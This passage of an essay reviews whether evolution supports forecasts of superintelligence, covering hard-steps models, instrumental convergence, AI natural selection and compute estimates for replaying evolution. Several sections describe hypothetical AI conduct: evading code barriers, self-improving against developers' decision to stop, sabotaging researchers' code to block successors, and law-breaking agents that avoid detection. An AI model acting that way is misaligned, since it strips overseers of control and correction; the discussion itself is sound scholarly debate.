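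The model leaves out one way that evolution could fail to produce intelligence. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets with animals, but usually in a form that can't develop into anything like a human brain. If the first form to appear filled all the available niches, a better one might never evolve. Very few planets would then produce intelligence, but on those that did, the timing would look ordinary.

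### What octopuses can rule out

This bias has less effect on evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Observers are bound to find that every innovation they needed evolved at least once among their ancestors, but not that it evolved again outside their own ancestry. Shulman and Bostrom therefore give weight to the intelligence of crows, elephants and octopuses.

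The octopus is the most useful of these, because its line separated from ours before either had a complex brain. Suppose that such a brain would usually take 560 billion years to evolve from our wormlike common ancestor, which lived at least 560 million years ago. The fact that our own ancestors evolved one would not be evidence against this. But the chance that the octopus's line would also evolve one within 560 million years would be only about one in a thousand. Since it did, it is very unlikely that evolving fairly complex brains from simple nervous systems is extraordinarily hard.

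The remaining objection is Lineweaver's, that intelligent animals share much of their evolutionary history. Nervous systems may have needed extraordinary luck to evolve, and so may some gene in these animals' wormlike common ancestor that made large brains possible half a billion years later. Eyes, for instance, evolved separately in many kinds of animal, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, inherited from a common ancestor. The laws of physics and the layout of the Solar System could also be unusually favourable.

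A crow's intelligence may also be of a kind that doesn't develop into human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to a chess program, which is hard to extend to other tasks. Convergence provides no evidence about how hard it is to evolve from the abilities of crows or octopuses to those of humans, because we know of only one lineage that has done it. But if the first species to do it tends to crowd out others, the lack of a second isn't strong evidence that it is hard.

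Shulman sees three possibilities: human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from a wormlike ancestor, the step from clever animals to humans is hard, or the ancestor, by luck, had a nervous system that was easy to extend. Studying other clever animals descended from that ancestor will not rule out the third possibility.

### A model in which intelligence is rare

Carter and Hanson assumed that some steps were hard and tried to count them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose the steps and used their dates to estimate how hard each one was. Their fullest model has four steps: the origin of life, complex cells (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. In the main version, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago, and the first three steps came 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years ago.

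To estimate the average waiting time for each step, the team started by giving equal probability to every tenfold range, such as one to ten million years or ten to a hundred million, from the time a fast bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. They then revised these probabilities using the dates, correcting for the fact that no observers would have evolved on a planet where the steps took too long.

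| Chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence in time | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

The observable universe contains roughly 10²⁴ stars, so in this model there is a probability of about 89 per cent that intelligence is too rare for us to expect another case among them.

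The dates have this effect because they are evidence only against short waiting times. If complex cells typically evolved within a million years, it would be very surprising that they took two billion here. But if they typically took a trillion years, or a billion trillion, observers would still find that they had taken a few billion at most. With the short times eliminated, most of the remaining probability is on very long ones.

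The strength of this result depends on the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years assumed for the average time a step takes, which doesn't come from the fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is controversial, and they calculated how far they would have to lower the limit to reverse the result. In a model with three steps, they would have to lower it to about 6 billion years to get even odds that intelligence has a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. They consider so low a limit unreasonable.

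They are right that nobody knows enough to impose it, but nobody can justify 10¹⁹ years either, and raising the limit would make intelligence seem rarer without new evidence. The model gives a good reason to take extreme rarity seriously, but we can't use it to work out how probable extreme rarity is, because that depends on the biology of each step.

The team gives some biological reasons to consider very long times. A chain of 300 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, could fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes, and a random search for the right one would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has favoured chains that fold easily. Before life began, there was no evolution to favour such chains. The origin of complex cells is also puzzling, since it isn't clear how one simple cell took in another when only complex cells have the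 machinery for swallowing cells. The model predicts that neither puzzle has an easy solution, but both may turn out to have one.

Finding that any step evolved twice independently would change the result more than finding earlier fossils would. Biologists think multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so they can be confident that it wasn't astronomically unlikely. But even if someone found complex cells from 3 billion years ago, the average time for such cells to evolve could still exceed a trillion years.

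Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also apply the model to red dwarfs, small stars that burn for about a trillion years. If intelligence requires four hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable for 200 times as long as the Earth would be 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, times as likely to produce it. If planets around red dwarfs were otherwise as suitable for life as ours, nearly all observers should live on them. We don't, so the researchers predict that these planets are less habitable by a factor of more than 10,000. Astronomers may be able to check this with climate models and observations.

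### Did life have to wait for the Earth?

Carter ruled out the idea that intelligence evolves easily, because he could think of no reason why it would then have arrived so late. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright, suggests a reason, which is that the Earth may have been unfit for complex life for most of its history. Oxygen, for example, reached levels that could support humans only within about the last 800 million years. If complex cells, animals and humans each evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed, there need not have been any hard steps. In that case, Mills and colleagues argue, humans evolved "on time" rather than early or late.

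Mills and colleagues also question the usual way of identifying hard steps, which is to look for traits that evolved only once. They think a trait can be unique without having been improbable. It may seem to have evolved only once because the other lineages that had it died out. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler foresaw this problem but argued that a trait built by many genes would be unlikely to vanish without leaving traces in later species.

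They concede that the history of life fits the hard-steps model quite well at first sight. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Some researchers treat such even spacing as a sign of hard steps.

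The candidate steps are spaced more evenly than the model predicts. Hard steps have equal gaps only on average. If five steps fall at random, the shortest of the four gaps between them takes up on average about 6 per cent of the total, and the longest about 52 per cent, more than eight times as much. The candidates may look so regular partly because of how researchers chose and dated them, so their spacing is poor evidence for either side.

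A harder problem for Mills and colleagues is that their explanation shifts Carter's coincidence from biology to geology. If oxygen held life back, we still need to know why it took billions of years to build up, and not a hundred million or a hundred billion. Its rise may also have been lucky. Nobody would exist on planets where oxygen never rose, so the same bias that hides improbable steps in biology can hide them in geology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of their model in which two late transitions became possible only after oxygen levels rose. Short waiting times became more probable, but the model still assigned more than 60 per cent of the probability to chances below one in 10¹². That figure depends on the same doubtful upper limit as their other results.

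Mills and colleagues present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. If geology sets the pace, for instance, planets like the Earth should tend to develop oxygen-rich air at similar ages. Astronomers would need to examine many such planets to test this.

### How much of the evolutionary argument survives

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observer bias weakens the evolutionary argument for AI but does "not cripple" it. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the argument has strong support. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the evidence is mixed and perhaps gives it moderate support. Convergent evolution is evidence against extreme difficulty in getting from the first nervous systems to clever animals, and the timing leaves little room for a series of hard steps after that. They also accept that, under SSA, everything we know about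 evolution on Earth is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

This conclusion is compatible with that of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, because the two teams study different periods of history. If the origin of life or of complex cells is extremely unlikely, almost no planets will have civilisations, however easily larger brains evolve once animals exist. We would then be unlikely to hear from aliens, but it would matter little to engineers, who already have computers and don't need to create cells.

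It would also mean that evolution has no general tendency to produce intelligence, since on most planets it would never get beyond something like bacteria, if it started at all. Any tendency would have to begin later, for example among animals. But humans are the only animals known to have built telescopes, and we were bound to find our own species however rarely such animals evolve.

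## Would an AI seek greater intelligence without an evolved drive?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun try to calm fears that intelligent machines would want to rule the world. They argue that intelligence doesn't create an urge to dominate, any more than horns do. People connect the two, they say, because our ancestors were often violent primates, among whom cleverness helped an individual gain rank. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent, yet they live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun suggest that if we had descended from elephants, we might connect intelligence with cooperation instead.

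They explain the survival instinct in a similar way. Animals have it because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. AI systems have no such ancestors, so they needn't have the instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

This reasoning applies at least as well to a drive toward intelligence. Natural selection made nearly all animals avoid death, but it doesn't seem to have given even humans a strong wish for greater general intelligence. We have little reason to expect machines to start out with an instinct that we lack. Still, an agent may have a good reason to pursue something even if it has no instinct to do so.

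### Greater intelligence as a means

Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any AI with goals would try to improve itself, because improvements last. A good move may win a chess program one game, but a better way of searching for moves will help it play better in every later game.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture transcript on the same ideas, thought it hopeless to try to stop a system from improving itself. If designers put a barrier around its code, the system would treat that as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build a second system to do the improved thinking. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and pointed out that people spend $8 billion on the self-improvement industry. That comparison proves little, because people who buy self-improvement products such as diet books aren't necessarily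 trying to become more intelligent.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some subgoals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving technology, acquiring resources, and enhancing one's own cognition. He combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, but it could still use greater intelligence to count them faster.

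Bostrom agrees with Zador and LeCun that an artificial mind needn't share the concerns of evolved creatures. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them. An AI could likewise seek greater intelligence as a means to an end, without having a drive to do so.

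The argument needs several premises:

1. The AI has goals, and chooses actions by predicting which will best achieve them.
2. It could still achieve those goals more fully, or with more certainty.
3. Greater intelligence would help it do so.
4. It is able to increase its intelligence, and recognises this.
5. The benefit is greater than the cost, including the loss of whatever else it could have done with the same time and resources.
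6. After the improvement, it will still pursue the same goals.

An intelligent system might not have goals in this sense. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats cognitive enhancement as one way of gaining power, but says it is debated whether every sufficiently capable AI must be an agent. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in a blog post about *The Selfish Machine* that two equally intelligent systems could have quite different aims, or none, and might do nothing.

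Omohundro thinks that AI systems will come to have clear goals because muddled ones are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles until she ran out of money, without ending up better off by her own standards. A system able to inspect itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. This explains how a system with muddled goals might end up with clear ones, but a system with no goals would have no reason to avoid the waste. Bostrom adds that inconsistency often does little harm. For example, an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can avoid losing money to a clever bookmaker by not betting.

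An AI with a modest goal may still have a reason to keep improving. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can recount them in case it made a mistake, then check the recount, and so on. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the AI has nothing better to do, it has a reason to continue, and perhaps to become better at checking.

### When improvement isn't worth the trouble

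Bostrom himself didn't think that every agent would always seek greater intelligence. If an agent can get reliable advice from experts, it may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Thinking also takes time, energy and storage. A sea squirt larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. (Bostrom says that academics sometimes notice something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

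Suppose that an AI has T hours in which to count as much sand as it can. By spending c hours on improving itself, it could count s times as fast for the rest of the time. Improvement is worthwhile if

s(T − c) > T

If T is 1,000 hours, c is 100 hours and s is 2, the AI would have 900 hours left after improving itself. It could then do as much counting as it would have done in 1,800 hours at its old speed, so it should improve itself. If T were only 150 hours, it would have 50 hours left after the improvement, enough for 100 hours' worth of counting at its old speed, so it should start counting at once.

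In the first case, the AI might then consider doubling its speed again. If this took 500 hours, it would have 400 left and would do 1,600 hours' worth of counting, less than the 1,800 it could do without the second improvement. It should therefore stop after the first improvement, much as selection stops favouring larger brains once their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. But if the first improvement also made the AI better at improving itself, the second might take only 50 hours, and the AI could then do 3,400 hours' worth of counting. We can't tell from instrumental convergence which of these is more realistic.

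Bostrom expects cognitive enhancement to be most valuable to an AI that has nearly unlimited goals and could become the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape the whole future. People worry most about this case, but it is a special case.

### Would an AI trust its successor?

An improved AI might not have the same goals as the original. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this would often be a good enough reason for an AI not to improve itself. If people should fear a more capable AI whose goals differ from theirs, then so should a less capable AI. (By "fear", Salib means only that the AI would act as if it were afraid.)

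An AI that makes paperclips might try to solve this problem by giving its successor the same goal. But if that goal is "make as many paperclips as I can", each system will count only its own paperclips, and the two will compete for metal.

A deeper problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares raise about human developers, is that training may not produce the intended goal. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. They then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half were useless.

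Similarly, the paperclip AI may have come to care about bending metal because bending metal earned it rewards. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to care about casting instead. The successor would then make more paperclips but do no bending, which would be a disaster by the first AI's goals. The first AI couldn't easily copy its real goals into the successor either, because they would be spread over billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret.

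Salib thinks that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of doing so, and making a successor share their goals. He expects them to recognise the danger first, since most people can understand it from a film such as *Terminator 2*. Far fewer people can build better AI, and nobody has learned how to give an AI exactly the goals they want. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

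If an AI could easily make a successor share its goals, it could improve itself without hesitation. But Salib points out that people would then probably find it easy to make AI share human goals too.

Omohundro had noticed the same danger but drew a milder conclusion. He expected systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything, because a change that altered their goals could do harm throughout their future. He and Salib differ mainly over how hard it would be for an AI to change itself safely.

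Some improvements, such as running on faster chips or making exact copies of itself, also carry less risk for an AI. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively safe but argues that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and that a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities. Copies would have the same goals, but they would become rivals if each cared only about its own output.

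Even a risky improvement can be worthwhile if the benefit is large enough. Suppose that p is the chance that the faster sand-counter will still care about sand, and that otherwise it will count none. An AI that wants the highest total on average should then improve itself if

p × s(T − c) > T

With 1,000 hours available and 100 spent on the improvement, the minimum values of p are:

| How much faster it would count | Chance of keeping its goal must be above |
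|---|---|
| 2 times | 56% |
| 10 times | 11% |
| 100 times | 1.1% |

An AI could therefore understand Salib's argument and still take the risk. It would be more cautious if a successor with different goals could make things worse, for example by washing away the beach.

The argument also assumes that the AI could keep pursuing its goals if it didn't improve. But Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expected to be replaced anyway by a system with unfamiliar goals would have less to lose by designing the replacement itself. Salib concludes instead that AIs might also try to stop people from building better systems, for instance by adding bugs to researchers' code. If they didn't try, or failed, the levelling-off he predicts might never happen.

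### How strong is the convergence?

Recent philosophical criticism has focused on how much the instrumental convergence thesis proves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who considered agents with randomly selected desires. He found that these desires make some choices more likely than others but don't guarantee them.

Such a bias can arise in a simple case. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other to a room where it can choose between two others. If it ranks the three outcomes at random, its favourite will be behind the second door two times out of three. If there were 99 outcomes behind the second door, the chance would rise to 99 per cent.

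Gallow found some bias toward keeping one's desires and toward choices that leave more options open later. But he found no bias toward self-preservation, and concluded that we shouldn't give better than even odds that such an agent will act to promote its own survival. His conclusion is closer to Zador and LeCun's view than to Omohundro's.

Greater intelligence resembles the second door because it usually lets an agent bring about more outcomes. But opening either door in the example has no downside, while becoming more intelligent takes time and may change the agent's goals. Developers also don't choose an AI's desires at random. They might create a system that wants to stay as it is, or one that wants to discover as much as possible, and we could learn very little about either from the odds for random desires.

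In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that people who expect a catastrophe from power-seeking AI need a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that its leading defences don't establish one. He criticises both the informal arguments and the mathematical theorems, including work by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Even if he is right, a weak form may be enough to answer the claim that an AI can't want greater intelligence unless it evolved to want it, because that claim fails if even some AI systems have good reasons to improve themselves. To support a forecast that AI will improve itself all the way to superintelligence, those reasons would also have to be common, outweigh the drawbacks at every stage, and survive each change to the system.

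*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will", because being smarter probably helps with whatever goals they have. This is reasonable for an AI with ambitious, long-term goals, but much less clear for one with a short, limited task, such as finishing a translation by four o'clock.

### Competition as natural selection

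Another reply to Zador and LeCun is that AI systems do undergo natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they meet Lewontin's three conditions for it: AI systems differ from each other, developers carry features over from one system to the next, and some systems spread more than others.

Hendrycks expects most selection among AI systems to come from competition between companies and between countries. Suppose that one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so the company that uses it may grow at the other's expense. Hendrycks also expects companies to hand over more decisions to AI, because those that insist on checking everything will fall behind. AI generations might last minutes instead of decades, he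 adds, so selection could change AI systems very quickly. He predicts that the most influential systems will be selfish, meaning that they will pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

This prediction is about selfishness, which is a different trait from a drive toward intelligence. A tapeworm serves its own interests well with almost no brain, and an AI might work hard to become more intelligent because it wanted to cure malaria.

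Intelligence does rise in his scenario, since he expects companies with less capable designs to copy more capable ones. But this would be a trend in the population of AI systems, and like the trend in Mery and Kawecki's fruit flies, it could continue even if no individual system wanted to improve.

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* in reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but think these conditions are too weak to support his conclusion. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of *Darwinian spaces*, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. Populations vary along several dimensions, such as how accurately their members copy themselves, how gradually fitness changes when a trait changes, and how far success depends on an individual's characteristics rather than luck. Typical living populations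 are in one region of this space. Most computer viruses are further out because they don't mutate, although some spread more than others. Empires are also further out because they don't have clearly separate offspring, although they compete and grow.

AI systems differ from typical living populations in several ways. Rival companies borrow each other's ideas, so their systems' lineages mix. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch, while evolution mostly makes small changes. Most importantly, people choose which systems to keep and can partly foresee the results.

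Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, so house cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. By this standard AI was still domesticated when they wrote, because GPT-4 hadn't produced GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich caution that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. As with dogs, the result depends on what the breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill.

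Hendrycks could answer that competition may force companies to breed something that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive conditions, because passengers and regulators insisted on it. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works. But they don't see why either difference would specifically favour selfishness. Similarly, they answer the worry that an AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it by saying that it would have to be selfish already.

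This is a good reply to Hendrycks's claim about where selfishness would come from, but it doesn't answer Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which Boudry and Friederich deliberately set aside.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would become dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human control, varying, and competing for computing power. Such competition still wouldn't guarantee greater intelligence, because a small program that copied itself quickly might spread faster than a large, clever one that needed a data centre. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that superintelligent systems would leave their development to blind selection when they could plan it themselves.

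### What the builders want

The comparison with domestication is reassuring about selfishness because AI developers mostly don't want selfish systems. But they do want more capable ones, so if breeders' wishes decide which traits spread, we should expect AI to become more intelligent for the same reason we should expect it not to become selfish.

Developers can also sustain selection for the same trait, which nature rarely does. Rain ended selection for deep beaks on Daphne Major within a few years, but developers can keep choosing the systems that solve the most problems for as long as they like.

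Programmers can improve an AI that doesn't want anything. They have made chess programs better for decades, although, as Boudry and Friederich note, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it was trained. It therefore can't want to become a better chess program. Bostrom lists designers' aims as a separate basis for predicting what an AI will do. If we know who will build a system and what they want from it, and they are competent, we can predict something about it before it exists.

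Developers may not care about intelligence for its own sake either. Some want profits, and some fear being overtaken. Salib reports that leading American AI companies justify continuing partly by saying that Chinese competitors would continue if they stopped. He considers two models of this race. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, so an agreement to slow down will fail unless someone can enforce it. In a *stag hunt*, each developer would prefer to hold back if the others did too, and races only because it doesn't trust them. If AI development is a stag hunt, enough trust could stop the race without changing what anyone ultimately wants.

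Developers can also give an AI system the task of building more capable AI. They already use AI systems to help build new ones, and a system that does this may be doing what they trained it to do, without any drive to become more intelligent itself. Salib's argument gives such a system a reason to refuse only if it has goals of its own that its successor might not share.

While developers keep trying to make AI systems more capable, it may be hard to tell whether an AI also wants to become more intelligent. The difference would matter most if developers decided to stop. Progress would end if it depended only on them, but an AI with its own reasons to improve itself might try to get around their decision.

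## Can superintelligence be projected from the human case?

People draw at least three conclusions about machines from human evolution:

- Evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers can produce it too.
- Intelligence rose from apes to humans, so it will go on rising in machines.
- Human intelligence isn't an upper limit, so machines can exceed it.

The fact that evolution has no goal defeats only one of these arguments, the projection from apes through humans to machines, though critics sometimes use it to reject them all. That projection works only if whatever raised intelligence in our ancestors is still at work and also acts on computers. If that cause was natural selection among hominins, there is no good evidence that it is still raising intelligence, and it does not act on computers. The projection has also failed once already, since human brains haven't kept growing at their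 earlier rate over the last 300,000 years. Supporters can answer that engineers will drive the rise from now on. That may be right, but then the evidence has to come from engineering rather than from the evolution of apes and humans.

The claim that engineers can match human intelligence assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce it, and that engineers can search for good designs about as well as evolution did. Neither assumption requires evolution to have a goal. Evolution's lack of a goal makes the second assumption more believable, because engineers can skip much of the selection that had nothing to do with intelligence.

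The claim that humans aren't an upper limit assumes that human intelligence stopped rising for reasons that don't apply to machines. Natural selection's lack of a goal supports this assumption too. If selection stopped favouring intelligence when a bigger brain no longer led to more offspring, then our level reflects the food supply and long childhoods of one kind of ape. A data centre can draw far more power than a brain and doesn't need a childhood. Bostrom adds that humans may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could build a civilisation. Culture changes much faster than brains do, so a species that slowly became cleverer would start building one as soon as it was clever enough. This is a good reason to doubt that the limit is at our level, but we can't infer from it how far above us the limit is or how hard it would be to reach.

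### If evolution could do it, can engineers?

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, human engineers probably can too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom find two arguments in this.

One argument from evolution is that producing intelligence can't be extremely hard, because blind evolution did it, so engineers will probably manage it too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument assumes some optimism about engineers, which has to be justified by something other than evolution. Someone who is sure that programmers can solve even extremely hard problems doesn't need the evidence from evolution. The argument is therefore most useful to people who have moderate confidence in engineers and want to know whether the problem is within reach.

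The other argument is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer, letting simulated creatures reproduce and keeping the cleverest. This requires much less insight into how intelligence works, but an enormous amount of computing power.

Both arguments assume that evolution can produce intelligence without extraordinary luck, but our existence doesn't establish that. If most planets like ours never produce intelligence, a single replay of evolution probably wouldn't either, and engineers would have to simulate a vast number of planets.

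### The price of a replay

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how fast a computer would have to be to replay the evolution of nervous systems in one year. They measure speed in FLOPS, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs per second. The calculation goes like this:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons. Honeybees have nearly ten times as many, but most small insects have only a few thousand. Giving every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons.
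2. Adding birds, reptiles, mammals and small sea creatures might multiply this by ten, to 10²⁵.
3. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS in a simple model. The most abstract models need only about 1 FLOPS per neuron, and the most detailed need about 10¹⁰.
4. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To fit a billion years into one, the computer must run 10⁹ times faster than life.

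The least demanding version therefore needs 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOPS, and the most demanding needs 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so their lower figure is a thousand times smaller than the product of their own inputs.

The difference affects their conclusion that even a century of progress in computing speed wouldn't be enough. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at about 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, a century would multiply speed by about 10¹⁵, bringing the supercomputer to 10³¹ FLOPS, their published minimum. Reaching the corrected minimum of 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, so their conclusion holds with the corrected figure.

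Almost none of this computation would go on our own ancestors. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, so together they had less than a ten-millionth of the total. An engineer who knew in advance which lineages would lead to intelligence could ignore nearly all the insects. In practice she wouldn't know, but she could drop the lineages that were making no progress.

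Evolution was also inefficient in other ways, besides the drawbacks of large brains and the effort spent on fighting parasites:

- Much of it went into the chemistry that gives cells their energy, which engineers don't have to reinvent because they can plug a computer into the wall. (The estimate already leaves this out, since it counts only neurons.)
- Weak selection for intelligence makes helpful mutations spread slowly, so any later improvement that builds on them has to wait.
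- A population can get stuck with a design that is better than every slight variation on it but much worse than some quite different design. Engineers could notice this and encourage bolder experiments, or set tests that become harder in small steps.
- The same fatal mutations keep occurring, and natural selection makes no use of the fact that similar mutations often have similar effects.

Shulman and Bostrom guess that engineers could save a factor of anywhere from 10⁵ to 10²⁵ by avoiding such waste. The two ends of that range lead to very different answers.

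| Saving from better search | FLOPS needed, cheapest neurons | FLOPS needed, most detailed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁴ |
| 10⁵ | 10²⁹ | 10³⁹ |
| 10¹⁰ | 10²⁴ | 10³⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁹ |

The smallest number in the table, 10⁹ FLOPS, is too low to be believable. A human brain has close to 10¹¹ neurons, so even at 1 FLOPS per neuron, a computer that slow couldn't simulate a single human brain in real time, let alone evolve one. The other numbers still range from only a thousand times the speed of the supercomputer of 2012 to a speed that nobody knows how to reach.

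The estimate also leaves out the computing power needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. If simulated creatures could evolve intelligence by proving theorems or playing simple games, their world would take very little computing power to simulate, and each brain might not need to run for a whole lifetime. A sceptic might insist that they need something like the real world, with weather and predators. Simulating that world down to its particles would be infeasible. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but they would have to do so in real time, so important steps might take millions of years.

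In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used an estimate like this in a draft report forecasting AI. Her forecast drew on six "biological anchors", which were guesses about the necessary computation based on living things. One anchor was evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations in total. The corrected minimum from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs is similar, at about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations over a year. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only about a tenth of the weight in her forecast and relied much more on comparisons with the human brain. Like the replay argument, the evolution anchor assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

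### Does rarity show that intelligence isn't worth its price?

The lack of a goal also creates a problem for people who use evolution to argue *against* superintelligence. The LessWrong post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, online by November 2011, provoked a long exchange about this problem. The post compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light finds new things only if they aren't moving out of range faster than the light improves. If each gain in intelligence takes more computation than the last, an AI might do better to use the intelligence it has rather than seek more.

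In the comments, one reader supported this by noting that only a few tens of species have become intelligent, which suggests that intelligence usually requires too many resources. Another replied that this is to be expected, because natural selection was never directed at producing intelligence, and that humans stopped becoming cleverer because they were clever enough to reproduce. On this view, we would need a case of strong and lasting selection for intelligence to learn from evolution what designers could achieve.

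The first reader answered that an AI wouldn't be aiming at intelligence either. An AI that wanted paperclips would make itself only as intelligent as was best for making paperclips. His opponent said that the AI's designers would be aiming at intelligence even if the AI wasn't. He also pointed out that a better design, however hard to find, can be copied almost indefinitely.

The second reader is right about the evidence from other species. A clam's lack of intelligence shows that a brain takes more energy than it is worth to an animal that lives on plankton and has little use for one. A company that rents out an AI system faces entirely different tradeoffs. But the first reader's general point still holds, because when intelligence serves some other purpose, it will stop increasing once the extra resources it requires outweigh the extra benefit. That applies to AI companies as much as to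 clams, though we can't learn from evolution where a company would stop.

The second reader argues that evolution is a poor guide to the resources engineers need to build intelligence because it selects for reproduction. If so, it is also a poor guide to how fast engineers will progress, though he didn't mention this. Anyone who dismisses the clams as irrelevant for this reason can't then treat the rise from apes to humans as the beginning of a trend.

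The post's other example, flight, shows that whether engineers outperform evolution depends heavily on what they are trying to do. The post notes that no aircraft can match an eagle's manoeuvrability. It also notes that a harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight, while one cargo version of the Boeing 747 can take off at almost double its empty weight. A commenter objected that this comparison is unfair to the aeroplane because bigger things are weaker for their weight. Even without correcting for size, engineers beat evolution at carrying cargo, which was their goal, but not at the manoeuvres an eagle uses to catch monkeys in trees, which they weren't trying to match.

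The post also asked why no learning program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A later comment reports that one had since done so. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. This is a small reason to be cautious about arguments based on what machines haven't done yet.

### How much of the rise was culture?

A commenter on the same post, also titled *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, wrote that intelligence "seems to have accelerating returns up to the level of a smart human". This is a more careful use of the human case. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours, and they live in a few African forests while people have been to the Moon. If a threefold difference in brain size produced that gap, another modest increase might have an equally dramatic effect.

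The Moon landing came some 300,000 years after brains had reached roughly their present size. People in the last ice age had brains at least as large as ours but no farms, writing or metal tools. Nearly all the differences between their lives and ours came from accumulated culture, the knowledge and techniques that each generation learns from the one before and adds to.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who got stranded in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people made into flour. Burke and Wills had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but didn't know all the steps for removing the fern's toxin, and they wasted away and died despite eating plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha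 took him in and fed him.

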